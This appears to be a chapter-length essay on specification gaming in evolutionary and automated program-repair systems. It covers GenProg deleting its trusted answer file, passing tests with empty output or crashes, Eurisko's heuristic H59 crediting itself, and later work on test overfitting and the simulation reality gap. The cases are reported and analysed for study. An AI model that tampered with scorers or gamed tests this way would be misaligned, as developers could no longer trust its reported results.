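Weimer told stranger stories four years later in a keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). In the slides, he compared automated repair to a whiny child who gets into the bath as told but doesn't wash, because nobody mentioned washing. He described each test in only a line or two, so the pseudocode below is a reconstruction.

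The first story came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the output was in order:

```
output = run(program, input)
for each neighbouring pair (x, y) in output:
    if x > y: return "fail"
return "pass"
```

GenProg's repair always returned an empty list. An empty list has no neighbouring pairs that could be out of order, so it passes the test. This is a measure loophole. Also requiring the output to be as long as the input wouldn't fully close it, because a program could return a row of zeros. The test has to check that the output contains the same items as the input, or compare it with a known answer.

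In the second story, the known answers were in a file. GenProg was repairing programs in assembly or binary form, and each test compared a candidate's output with that file:

```
run(program), saving its output in your-output.txt
if contents(your-output.txt) == contents(trusted-output.txt):
    return "pass"
```

One candidate deleted trusted-output.txt and printed nothing. If the computer treats a missing file as an empty one, the candidate's empty output matches it. This is scorer tampering, because the candidate removed the file that the test used to check its output.

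Lehman and colleagues add that many perfect scores appeared suddenly, because the deletion gave full marks to the candidate's peers as well. The pseudocode above does not explain this, since a peer that printed anything would still fail. A slightly different test would:

```
differences = lines listed by compare(your-output.txt, trusted-output.txt)
if differences is empty: return "pass"
```

With the trusted file gone, the comparison lists no differences, whatever a candidate printed. Sims's falling creatures spread because they outscored the rest, but the candidate that deleted the file would have had no advantage, because the scores stopped distinguishing between candidates. GenProg could have accepted almost any of them as a finished repair.

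The third story concerns a guard against programs that never finish. It measured processor time:

```
while program is still running:
    if processor_time(program) > limit:
        stop(program)
        return "fail"
```

Some candidate programs went to sleep forever. A sleeping program uses almost no processor time, so it never reaches the processor-time limit. A limit on elapsed time would catch it.

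It is less clear that these sleepers earned a good score. Lehman and colleagues say GenProg produced them in response to the limit, which suggests that selection favoured them. Weimer's slide lists them among GenProg's creations that need a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. Other candidates on the slide killed the process that started them, used up the computer's memory until Linux began killing programs (sometimes GenProg itself), or emailed the developers so often that Amazon's cloud service warned them about spam. Random mutation can produce all of these without any reward. A sleeper would gain only from a test that a program can pass without finishing, such as one that only checks that a forbidden word is absent from the output.

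Weimer's talk is the earliest traceable account of the three exploits by a GenProg developer. Lehman and colleagues cite it for the sorting and sleeping exploits, but for the deleted file they cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010). That paper does not describe that exploit, but it does report that the team ran candidates in a virtual machine, that some did not stop when sent the usual signals, and that the team had to leave out two programs from the earlier experiments because the test equipment could not isolate badly behaved variants.

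In 2009, Weimer and colleagues had already recommended a sandbox because a program that removes one temporary file might evolve into one that deletes every file on the system. They were worried about damage to the computer, but a candidate that deletes only the answers does almost no damage and still makes the result of the experiment meaningless.

### A test run by the program under test

Weimer also described a fault in the tests for PHP, a programming language used on many websites. A patch that made PHP crash every time could register as a success. He presented it as a problem of fitting two pieces of test software together, and asked who would be responsible if it happened at a company.

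Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, later traced what appears to be the same fault through the code. When a program ends, Unix returns a status number whose upper 8 bits hold the program's own exit code, with 0 meaning success. The lower 8 bits record whether something killed it. GenProg's test software threw away the lower 8 bits and accepted the patch if the rest was 0:

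| What happened | Status | After removing the lower 8 bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every test passed (exit code 0) | 0 | 0 | Accepted |
| A test failed (exit code 1) | 256 | 1 | Rejected |
| A memory error crashed the program (signal 11) | 11 | 0 | Accepted |

The script that ran the tests was also written in PHP, and it ran on the patched PHP interpreter. A bad patch could therefore break the script meant to detect it, or make the script report success after a test had failed. Of the 196 patches that GenProg's developers had released for 28 PHP defects, only 29 produced the right output on the tests.

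By the time of his talk, Weimer was advising people to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass the tests they gave a repair system. He also wrote that the quality of a repair is the minimum of the quality of the technique and the quality of the tests. On this view, a better search can't make up for poor tests. The fault had affected published work as well as an early run, since the team's 2012 results included the PHP patches.

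### Passing the tests and being correct

According to the 2012 results, GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. Qi and three colleagues at MIT downloaded the patches and tests and checked whether each patch was plausible, meaning that the program then gave the right output for every input in the tests, and whether it was correct, meaning that it removed the defect. They also examined two related systems, AE and RSRepair, which replaces GenProg's evolution with random search.

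| System | Defects tried | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's 55 fixes came from 414 patches, several for each defect, and 304 of the patches were not even plausible. Besides the PHP fault, Qi and colleagues blamed what they called weak proxies, tests that check something easier than the output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's own developers had written these scripts. Such tests may have served the developers well enough, because a human programmer fixing an image library is unlikely to make it exit with code 0 without producing the image.

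The other 110 patches were plausible, but only 5 were correct. Qi and his colleagues found that 104 of the 110 amounted to deletions, which either removed code or made the program leave a function early. Typically, only the negative test used the feature with the bug, so removing the feature made every test pass. One patch for libtiff removed a faulty safety check, which reopened a security hole that let an attacker run code on the machine. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

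The 304 bad patches that scored well without producing the right output during the test had gamed it, as Sims's tall creatures had. The 105 that were plausible but wrong produced the right output during the test but failed on other inputs, more like Thompson's tone detector, which failed in the cold. A stricter check of the output would have caught the first group, but catching the second would have required testing more inputs.

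GenProg finds deletions easily, because a third of its mutations are deletions and a single one may be enough to pass the tests. A real repair often needs a condition that exists nowhere else in the program, and GenProg can't write one. To see how much of GenProg's success depended on deletion, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali works through a fixed list of edits, without evolution. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other systems. Random search and Kali's fixed list produced the same kinds of failures as GenProg when the tests were the same, so these failures don't depend on anything peculiar to evolution.

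Long and Rinard, two of the four researchers, were also developing rival repair systems, and the team itself judged which patches were correct. But it wrote and published a test exposing the error in each plausible patch it rejected, so others could check its verdicts. The benchmark was also unfair to GenProg because, by the team's count, 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what a program did rather than bugs.

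### When better tests leave nothing to find

Weimer reports in his slides that adding tests improved the repairs for the web server and the sorting program. Lehman and colleagues write that, for GenProg's exploits generally, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to improved programs. Qi and colleagues tried this on the large benchmark by correcting the test software, adding tests that exposed the bad patches, and rerunning GenProg wherever it had produced an incorrect patch. It found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all wrong. After they added tests against those, it found no more patches.

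They offered two explanations. The first is that GenProg's edits may be unable to express most of the correct repairs. Another system, SPR, could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg's edits could express only 3 of those patches. The second is that the score gives the search little guidance. When only one test exposes the defect, the original program already passes all the others, and a half-finished repair usually scores no better than no repair. The search then has no partial improvements to build on, as in Layzell's first attempts to evolve an oscillator.

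Closing loopholes, the usual remedy, produces real solutions only when the search can reach them. When Sims stopped rewarding falls, selection could still find creatures that walked or shuffled. If the search can't reach any real solution, closing the loopholes only turns false successes into failures. That is still useful, because a developer can do more with a clear failure than with a patch that reopens a security hole.

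Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, treated the problem as overfitting, the statistical term for when a model fits the data used to choose it but not new data. They pointed out that earlier evaluations had used the same tests to produce a patch and to judge it. The programs they tried to repair were students' answers to introductory C exercises, and each exercise had two independent sets of tests. The course instructor wrote one set from the assignment, and a tool generated the other from a correct solution to run every branch of its code. The researchers could give a repair system one set and grade its patch with the other.

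The patches did much worse on the tests they had not been selected to pass. If a student's program already passed most tests, a repair was as likely to break some of the unseen tests as to fix them. Smith and colleagues found that patches by novice programmers overfitted too, and that the automatic repairs were no worse. That comparison makes the result less damning for the tools, but it covers only beginners and very small programs. Professional developers working on a large program know many requirements that no test checks.

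*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a trial of two methods for generating extra tests automatically, using 224 bugs in Java programs. The extra tests often changed which patch the system produced, but they were not effective at turning an incorrect patch into a correct one. A generated test needs an expected answer as well as an input. In 2013, Weimer had told his audience that researchers had many ways to create inputs, but that it was harder to determine what the program should do with them.

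### The replies, and patch correctness in 2025

GenProg's developers seem not to have published a point-by-point answer to Qi's figures, but some of them joined the work on better ways to measure program repair. Claire Le Goues, who had helped create GenProg, was one of Smith's co-authors. She, Forrest and Weimer also worked on *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (2015), which called for benchmarks with a deterministic way to decide whether a system has repaired a defect.

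In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), GenProg's four original developers accept that tests are always a partial specification, and that somebody can always construct a program that satisfies the tests but not the unwritten requirements. Researchers now usually judge a patch by comparing it with a human developer's repair, which the four developers consider too strict. They give the example of a GenProg patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server, that limits a certain kind of label to 127 values. The human repair has no such limit, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 labels, so the two behave identically in practice.

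They also defend some deletions. In an earlier experiment, GenProg closed a security hole in PHP by disabling one kind of text replacement. When they then replayed 12,000 past requests to a web server, the share of responses that changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. If the hole is dangerous and no human is available to fix it, losing a rarely used feature may be better than leaving the hole open.

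These are fair points about particular patches, but they do little to support the 2012 total. Qi's team had an input on which each rejected patch failed, so it wasn't rejecting patches merely for looking different from the human repair. And a version of gzip that can't decompress files lacks the feature most people need it for.

As of 2025, Le Goues and colleagues still regarded repair quality as an open problem. Tests remain the standard way to guide or judge repairs, including those written by machine-learning systems in response to bug reports. The developers they spoke to had become more willing to correct slightly wrong suggestions from tools such as ChatGPT. Le Goues and colleagues cited a 2024 study in which correct suggestions made people much more likely to fix a bug, while overfitted ones made them less likely to, by a smaller margin. They therefore expected training programmers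 to judge proposed patches to become more important.

A 2023 lecture titled *Repairing Automated Repair* introduced patch quality with the "cobra effect", named after a story in which officials pay for dead cobras and people start breeding them. The lecture was part of a University of Massachusetts course run by Yuriy Brun, another of Smith's co-authors.

### Eurisko and the rule that took the credit

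Eurisko, a much older program, interfered with its own scoring without deleting anything. Douglas Lenat began work on it in 1976 and continued at Stanford University. He meant it to make discoveries in many fields, such as mathematics and chip design, by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb. His earlier program, the Automated Mathematician, was limited to one field. Eurisko's heuristics could also examine and change other heuristics, and even the program's own code.

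Eurisko's heuristics proposed its changes, rather than random mutation over successive generations, so it was not strictly an evolutionary algorithm. Lenat doubted that blind variation was enough even in biology, and suggested in 1980 that DNA might contain heuristics that steer its mutations. But Eurisko did produce variants, score them and rely more on the ones that scored well, which made a similar failure possible.

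Each concept and each heuristic had an entry with labelled slots, one of which held a number for its Worth, up to about 1,000. Eurisko gave more attention to entries with high Worth. It also recorded which heuristics had contributed to a discovery, so that it could reward them if the discovery proved valuable. In simplified form, the rule for assigning credit was:

```
for each valuable discovery d:
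    for each heuristic h listed as a discoverer of d:
        raise the Worth of h
```

Lenat told the story himself in *EURISKO: A program that learns new heuristics and domain concepts* (1983). One of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. He and his colleagues were excited but could not see what it did that was so useful. When they monitored it, they found that it amounted to this:

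```
if a new conjecture has high Worth:
    add "H59" to its list of discoverers
```

H59 discovered nothing, but it changed the list of names to be credited, and the credit rule, working as written, rewarded every name on it. H59 had tampered with the scorer, and more subtly than GenProg did by deleting a file, because the records stayed in place and looked normal.

Lenat found this type of trick hard to prevent. An obvious safeguard would check whether a heuristic had contributed before adding its name, but the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard. He eventually moved a small part of the program to a protected level that the rest could not modify. GenProg's file of answers needed the same kind of protection. Unlike GenProg's access to its answers, however, the access that H59 exploited was deliberate, because a program that improves its own methods has to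 be able to change them. Eurisko could no longer improve the parts that Lenat protected.

He reported another odd heuristic in the same paper. It proposed that all heuristics created by the machine were bad and that Eurisko should delete them. Because the machine had created this heuristic too, Eurisko deleted it early on, and the problem went away.

The journalist George Johnson gave a similar account of the first heuristic in *Eurisko, The Computer With A Mind Of Its Own* (1984), and said it had learned to cheat. Lenat's account is better evidence because he had inspected the program and published within a few years of the event. He treated the trick as one example of a general way to bypass Eurisko's evaluation, and responded by changing the program's structure.

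In Eurisko's most famous success, Lenat used it to design a fleet that won a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game, in 1981. The fleet had 96 ships, most of them stationary, with light armour and many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules extensively, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet that took advantage of a rule allowing it to destroy its own ships. They then said they would abolish the tournament if it won a third time, and Lenat withdrew it. Whether Eurisko cheated depends on whose wishes count. Lenat had wanted to win within the rules, which the program did, but the organisers had wanted an interesting contest between fleets, and for them its designs exploited a loophole.

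Lenat kept Eurisko's source code private during his lifetime, so other researchers could not check how it assigned credit. People found the code in public archives in 2023, and someone had it running again by 2024. Researchers can now examine the system that rewarded H59, though a new run may never produce another heuristic like it.

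## What the cases share, where they differ and how they were reported

Eurisko's self-crediting rule is the oldest case in the table below. "By" before a year means the case happened in that year or earlier. Two entries, Tierra's parasites and the tone detector, are not strictly gaming, but people often describe them alongside the others.

| Case | Date | What counted | What the candidates exploited | Kind | Repair | Account |
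|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's rule H59 | By 1983 | Credit for discoveries | Access to the list of discoverers | Scorer tampering | Protected code | Contemporaneous |
| Tierra's parasites | By 1991 | Survival | Neighbours' copying code | None, since Ray allowed it | None | Contemporaneous |
| Falling creatures | By 1994 | Speed over the ground | Height at the start | Measure loophole | Collapse before the test | Contemporaneous |
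| Twitching swimmers | By 1994 | Swimming speed | Numerical errors | Simulator exploit | Better physics | Recalled in 2018 |
| PolyWorld's cannibals | By 1994 | Survival | Newborns' free energy | Simulator exploit | Parents supply the energy | Contemporaneous |
| Tone detector | By 1996 | Difference in output voltage | Physics of one part of a chip | Failure to generalise | Tests on several chips (proposed) | Contemporaneous |
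| Aircraft brakes | About 1997 | Penalties in simulated landings | Mishandled numbers | Simulator exploit | Corrected simulator | Recalled in 2002 and 2018 |
| Seismic layouts | By 1999 | Alignment of echoes | Unstated geological knowledge | Measure loophole | An expert rejected them | Contemporaneous |
| Evolved radio | By 2002 | Steady signal near 25 kHz | Radio waves from PCs | Measure loophole | None reported | Contemporaneous |
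| Avida's test | By 2005 | Copying speed in a test | Gap between test and population | Measure loophole | Third attempt worked | Magazine in 2005, details recalled in 2018 |
| Jumping creatures | About 2008 | Height of the jump | Tall bodies | Measure loophole | New measure, which also failed | Recalled in 2018 |
| GenProg's deleted answers | By 2013 | Match with stored answers | Access to the answer file | Scorer tampering | Changed tests or banned behaviour | Talk in 2013 |
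| Carbon atoms | Undated | Low energy | Model outside its normal range | Simulator exploit | One patch, then abandoned | Recalled in 2018 |

### Why the loophole came first

Lehman and colleagues suggest that evolution often finds it simpler to exploit a loophole in the measure than to reach the result the researcher wanted. This explanation fits most of these cases. Suppose that one random body in a thousand scores well by falling over, and one in a million can walk. Sims's runs produced about 24,000 creatures each. If every creature were drawn at random, a run would almost certainly include a faller but would have only a 2.4 per cent chance of including a walker. Evolution does better than random draws because it builds on partial successes. But once fallers make up most of the population, most offspring are variants of fallers.

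This explanation can become circular, because the usual evidence that a loophole was easy to reach is that evolution reached it. A few experiments offer better evidence. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built robots with two wheels and two light sensors, and let evolution set the strength of the connections between them. In a well-known design, each sensor drives the opposite wheel and the robot steers smoothly towards a light. Many of the evolved robots reached the light by spinning instead. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible settings made a robot spin, while only a tiny share had the delicate balance the classic design needed. Spinning wasn't a cheat, since the robots did reach the light, but the experiment shows that the number of settings that produce a behaviour can determine whether it evolves.

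Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune had similar evidence from a case of real gaming. They wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison, so they changed which were which every generation to keep evolution from building in the answers. Some networks did very well with almost no connections, ignoring most of what their sensors detected. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by reversing its last result. A network that small is presumably much easier to evolve than one that learns.

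Ease is only part of the explanation. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert that completed the first level in a particular sequence, after which the game failed to move on and kept awarding points. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug. It raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million, so once evolution had found it, no player that didn't use it could compete.

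### Repairs that held and repairs that failed

Ellefsen and his colleagues solved their problem by presenting the objects in random order. Ofria tried much the same remedy in Avida by giving his test random inputs, but the organisms' copying speed still rose. Randomizing worked on the neural networks because their trick depended entirely on the alternating order, while Ofria's organisms could still benefit from looking slow once by chance.

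A repair seems to last when it removes whatever let the exploit raise the fitness score. Sims let his creatures collapse before the test, which took away the energy they had gained from standing tall. In the 2005 video game NERO, robots that were supposed to learn to walk around walls wiggled up them instead, until the developers fixed a bug in the game engine. Krčah, by contrast, replaced one measure of jumping with another that a tall body could also satisfy, and the physicists in the carbon story blocked only the arrangement they had seen. But a repair may look final only because the researcher got an acceptable result and stopped looking.

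Some researchers did not want to fix anything. Thompson wanted circuits that used the physics of the chip, and Ray wanted creatures that exploited one another. Whether a result counts as a failure can depend almost entirely on what the researcher wanted, as two robots in the 2018 collection show.

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted to give a six-legged robot many gaits so that it could keep walking after damage. Their algorithm searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Another team disabled a robot arm's gripper to see how the arm would move a small box without grasping it. The arm learned to hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open.

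Both robots got around a limit that the researchers had thought was firm. Lehman and colleagues classify the elbow-walker as a valid solution that exceeded expectations, and the arm as a case of unintended debugging that undermined the experimenters' intent. The distinction is reasonable, because Cully's team wanted unusual gaits and the other team wanted a gripper that stayed shut, but drawing it requires knowing those aims as well as how the robots behaved.

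### What reached print and what did not

These stories had served for years as comic relief in talks, and the organisers of the 2018 collection had reason to worry that retelling would garble them. The introduction to a 2018 podcast with the organisers, Software Engineering Daily's *Digital Evolution with Joel Lehman, Dusan Misevic, and Jeff Clune*, describes a creature that was supposed to do a flip and grew so tall that it could turn its top upside down by leaning over. The collection contains no such experiment, and the description seems to mix Sims's toppling walkers with Krčah's upside-down jumpers.

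Like Taubes before it, the collection exaggerates how much Thompson's circuit depended on the temperature of his laboratory. Thompson did not co-author it, so its account of his circuit is not first-hand.

Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why most such stories stayed out of the literature. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper. The failures were often irrelevant to the research question or hindered work on it. And by convention, papers report the final, successful experiments as if there had been no others. They add that reviewers often punish researchers who depart from this convention.

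Feldt's work is good evidence for the point about research questions, because he wrote about the same experiment for two purposes. In 1998 he asked whether genetic programming could produce programs that fail on different inputs, and he left the simulator's fault out of his paper. By 2002 he was designing a tool for finding faults in software, so he described the episode because it was now relevant. Similarly, one of the stated purposes of Taylor and Massey's 2001 paper was to point out the deficiencies of physics engines, so the exploding creatures were relevant to it.

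The subjectivity of surprise better explains why the published accounts were impersonal than why other cases went unreported. In 1994 Sims presented the falling creatures as something an experimenter may need to prevent and explained how, but he did not say when he first saw one or what he thought of it. Still, the rule against personal reactions can't have been strict, since Sims's "amusing" and Thompson's "utterly absurd" were both published.

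There is less evidence about reviewers. Lehman and colleagues give no example of a reviewer who objected to an account of a failed run. In one of their anecdotes, reviewers of a paper on Avida noticed that the populations fell into two distinct types. When the researchers investigated, they found that some organisms had doubled the length of their genomes through an unplanned quirk in how they copied themselves. However, these reviewers were asking about odd data in the paper, not about runs the researchers had left out.

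Researchers may also fail to recognise that a result is worth reporting. During her doctoral work on a simulation called Aevol, Carole Knibbe told the bioinformatician Laurent Duret that her only clear result was a link between mutation rate and genome size, including the amount of non-coding sequence, and that it was surely trivial. He told her the part about non-coding sequences was "a scoop", and it led to a new line of research. The collection does not mention embarrassment, but it may have kept other results from being published, because a researcher who admits to one serious bug invites doubts about the rest of the simulator.

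The collection goes further and claims that the phenomenon is common knowledge among experienced researchers but "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". Taken literally, this is wrong. According to the paper's own introduction, some of these results had been published. Sims printed his warning about bugs in both of his 1994 papers, and Taylor and Massey wrote in 2001 that few readers of their journal could be unaware of his work. In the field's bibliography, Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Karl Sims* includes two short quotations from the SIGGRAPH paper, one of which is the sentence about creatures inevitably exploiting bugs.

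Thompson's paper is a different kind of counterexample, because his circuit's oddities were among his main findings and he had every reason to publish them. Feldt's case gives the collection more support. His account of the fault appeared in a technical report from his department, which he then included in his thesis. He noted there that he had submitted a condensed version to a journal.

Seven of the thirteen cases in the table were described in an academic publication at the time. Ray, Thompson, and Bird and Layzell presented theirs as discoveries. The other four accounts, by Lenat, Sims, Yaeger, and Mansanne and colleagues, describe something going wrong. The table is a selection of famous cases, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how often researchers reported such failures in general.

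It would be fairer for the collection to say that the published accounts were scattered and brief. They appeared in papers on graphics, artificial life, geophysics and machine learning, with no common name that a reader could search for. In 2002 Feldt had already quoted Peter Bentley, later a co-author of the 2018 collection, complaining that bugs went unreported.

### Cheating, elegance and intention

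In his 1994 papers, Sims calls falling on to the cube "inelegant" but never uses the word "cheating", which he applies to the outtakes on his website. The outtakes are undated, so it isn't clear when he began to talk about his creatures this way. Ray wrote about cheating in 1991, but he used the word as biologists do, for organisms that benefit from cooperation without contributing. The 2018 collection is much more playful. It describes a "rogue candidate" in GenProg, "creative mischief" that the programmers outwit, and wall-climbing robots that eventually "acquiesced" and walked around.

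"Cheating" suggests that the creature is at fault and "bug" suggests that the simulator is, while "inelegant" expresses the researcher's taste. None of these words suggests a fault in the score, but Mansanne and colleagues placed the fault there when they wrote about debugging the fitness function.

Sims relied on taste more than his formulas suggest. When he compared different ways of pairing creatures for the contest over the cube, he had no overall measure of success, so he judged the results himself and preferred the arrangement that produced the most "interesting" ones. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argued in *The Power of Simulation* that a designer's intentions are implicit in the fitness criteria and become explicit when he steps in to encourage interesting results or prevent inelegant ones. One of her examples was the handicap for tall creatures, which made clear, as the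 original score had not, that Sims objected to falling.

Hayles had also observed audiences watching Sims's film. Even people who knew they were looking at computer programs cheered the winners and laughed at the losers. She thought this was more than a mistake, because Sims had designed the contests and images in ways that invited it. "The creatures may not have motives and intentions, but the programmer does," she wrote. On her account, viewers who see purpose in the creatures are detecting traces of Sims's own purpose.

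She compared the creatures to a small Lego robot that follows a white line on a black floor. The robot has three rules: turn right when the floor changes from white to black, turn left when it changes from black to white, and otherwise go straight. A viewer might think the robot has some internal picture of the line. One of Sims's creatures was similarly simple. It seemed to check the positions of the cube and its opponent at the start of the contest and then ignore them.

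Hayles also drew on a study in which the psychologist Joan Lucariello gave young children descriptions of events and asked them to explain what had happened. The children told the most stories about unexpected behaviour, such as a girl who cries when she sees her birthday cake and pours water over the candles. This may help to explain why people remember and retell stories about the creatures that fell over, but not about the thousands that shuffled along.

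Hayles's essay describes an exploit that appears in neither of Sims's 1994 papers. Some creatures, she wrote, grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. Real animals can't travel this way, because the forces between two parts of the same body cancel out, but a bug in how the simulator handled momentum made it possible. She was writing when people still watched the film on videotape, so her account is much older than the 2018 collection. It resembles the story of the grasshoppers that threw themselves into the air by knocking two body parts together, but her creatures travelled rather than jumped. Either Sims had seen several bugs of this kind or one story changed as people retold it.

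Ray's intentions for Tierra were just as hard to separate from its results. In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, Hayles found that Ray's accounts mixed what he intended, what the program did and what it resembled in biology. When he called a piece of code a parasite, for example, he was both describing how it worked and interpreting it.

The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich examined the question of intention across artificial life research, beyond individual experiments. In the 1990s he studied the field's researchers in person, mainly at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems in New Mexico. His book *Silicon Second Nature* (University of California Press, 1998) examines the simulated worlds together with the people who built them. He argued that researchers had built the assumptions of their own culture into their programs, including their ideas about sex and reproduction.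 *Scientists who need to get ALife*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, called him a "radical anthropologist".

Helmreich's argument is harder to test than Hayles's. When a creature toppled over instead of walking, Sims could see at once that he hadn't got what he wanted. A cultural assumption shared by all the researchers would not have surprised them in this way, so they would have had no reason to fix it or tell a story about it.

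## The general lessons the field did draw

Some failures recurred so often that researchers stopped fixing them one at a time and looked for general methods. Robot builders had the strongest reason to do this, because a controller that works only in a simulator is useless to them. In 1992 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, called it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey quoted his warning and then tested how far a simulator could be trusted.

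### How much noise a simulator needs

Jakobi and his colleagues worked at the University of Sussex with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They built a simulation of it by measuring how its wheels and sensors responded and fitting equations to the results. A real Khepera never responds exactly the same way twice, so they added random variation, or noise, to the simulated sensors and motors. They compared three levels: no noise, the amount they had measured on the robot, and double that amount.

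They evolved neural networks for two tasks. In the first, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a small arena without hitting four cardboard cylinders. Its score was

F = V(1 − √D)

where V is the total speed of the wheels and D the net difference between the left and right wheels. The formula rewards fast, straight driving and does not mention obstacles. An earlier version by other researchers had included a term for staying away from objects, but Jakobi and his colleagues dropped it, because in a cluttered arena a robot has to avoid objects to keep going fast and straight. In the second task, the robot had to drive to a desk lamp.

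There were five runs for each task at each noise level, 30 in all. The researchers loaded the evolved networks on to a real Khepera and gave each a mark out of ten for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The averages were:

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

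The marks were subjective, and each average covers only five runs, so the table is modest evidence on its own. Two of the networks show more clearly what went wrong.

One network had evolved without noise. In the simulator, the robot it controlled turned exactly 90 degrees each time and circled the arena indefinitely. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it could not settle into that circuit, and it ran into things because the network was blind on one side.

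The other had evolved with double noise. It had two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors received too little light to register. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally pushed the readings up and drove the robot forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall, and it got 2 out of 10.

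Husbands and Harvey had suggested in 1992 that extra noise might blur a simulator's errors. But the noise was itself an error, and the second network shows that a controller could come to depend on it.

### Simulations that leave most things out

Evolving controllers on real robots avoids the problem but takes too long. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cited an experiment in which a Khepera needed 65 hours to evolve collision-free driving. A more accurate simulator also has a price, because it takes longer to build and runs more slowly. Jakobi proposed to accept an inaccurate simulator and make its inaccuracies useless to the controllers. His method has three steps:

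1. Choose the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, and model those. Jakobi called them the base set. Everything else in the simulation, which he called its implementation aspects, is there only because the program needs some value to run.
2. Change every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on one of them will then do well in some trials and badly in others.
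3. Change the base set slightly between trials too, so that a controller has to tolerate errors in the model.

The changes have to come between trials, because a network can evolve to rely on steady noise just as it can on a wall. The network that needed noise to reach the lamp had it in every trial.

Jakobi tested the method on a task that required memory. A Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and at a T-junction had to turn towards the side where the light had been. His simulator used two separate straight corridors instead of a T-junction. The robot drove down the first, and the program then rotated it by 90 degrees and put it in the middle of the second. The wall now behind the robot should have had an opening, so Jakobi treated that wall as an implementation aspect. The sensors facing it returned high values in some trials, low values in others and random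 values in the rest. He also varied the corridors' width between 13 and 23 centimetres, along with their length, the robot's starting angle and the size of the lit section. For the third step, he gave the wheels a small random bias in each trial and changed how the infrared sensors responded to distance.

The simulator was about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. A network that did the task reliably typically evolved within about 1,000 generations, which took four hours. Each generation involved 300 evaluations, each of ten 15-second trials, so the same run on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then tested one evolved network in a real maze, and it turned the correct way in all 60 trials. A third of the trials used a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

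Jakobi named several limits of the method. Programmers can't easily spot every implementation aspect, since many are accidental by-products of the programming. If the trials vary too much, no reliable controller evolves. A minimal simulation also rules out discoveries like Thompson's tone detector, which Jakobi admired, because evolution can use only what the programmer has put in.

Jakobi saw this last restriction as partly an advantage, and illustrated it with an example from outside evolution. In a well-known story, the US military trained a neural network to recognise tanks in photographs, but all the pictures with tanks were taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network learned to tell the time of day instead. Jakobi gave no source for the story, which may be a legend. His use of it still shows that in 1997 a roboticist could connect his own problem with one in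 a system that learned from examples.

### Predicting where the simulator is wrong

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and his colleagues in Paris objected that Jakobi had given no general rule for choosing what to vary or by how much, and that the choice is especially hard for robots with legs. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) measured the gap between simulated and real performance on a four-legged robot with eight motors, scoring it by how far it walked in 10 seconds. They evolved its gait in a simulator ten times. The best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in the simulator and 411 on the real robot, where the standard deviation was 425 millimetres.

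Only two numbers controlled the gait, so the researchers could test 5,500 combinations on the real robot and 5,500 in the simulator, then map the results of each. The simulator's map had four main peaks, and the real robot's had a single important peak that overlapped with part of one of the four. Many gaits in the overlap covered more than 900 millimetres both in the simulator and on the real robot, about as far as gaits that people had tuned by hand. The simulator was accurate for some gaits and badly wrong for others, and a search by score alone could not distinguish them.

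Mouret and colleagues therefore gave the search a second objective, a prediction of how well each gait would transfer to the real robot. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Evolve a population of 40 gaits in the simulator, selecting for both distance and predicted transferability.
2. Every 20 generations, take the gait that differs most from the others and try it on the real robot.
3. Compare the robot's real path with its simulated path, and use the difference to update the predictions for all the other gaits.
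4. After 200 generations, discard the gaits whose predicted transferability is too low and choose the one that goes furthest.

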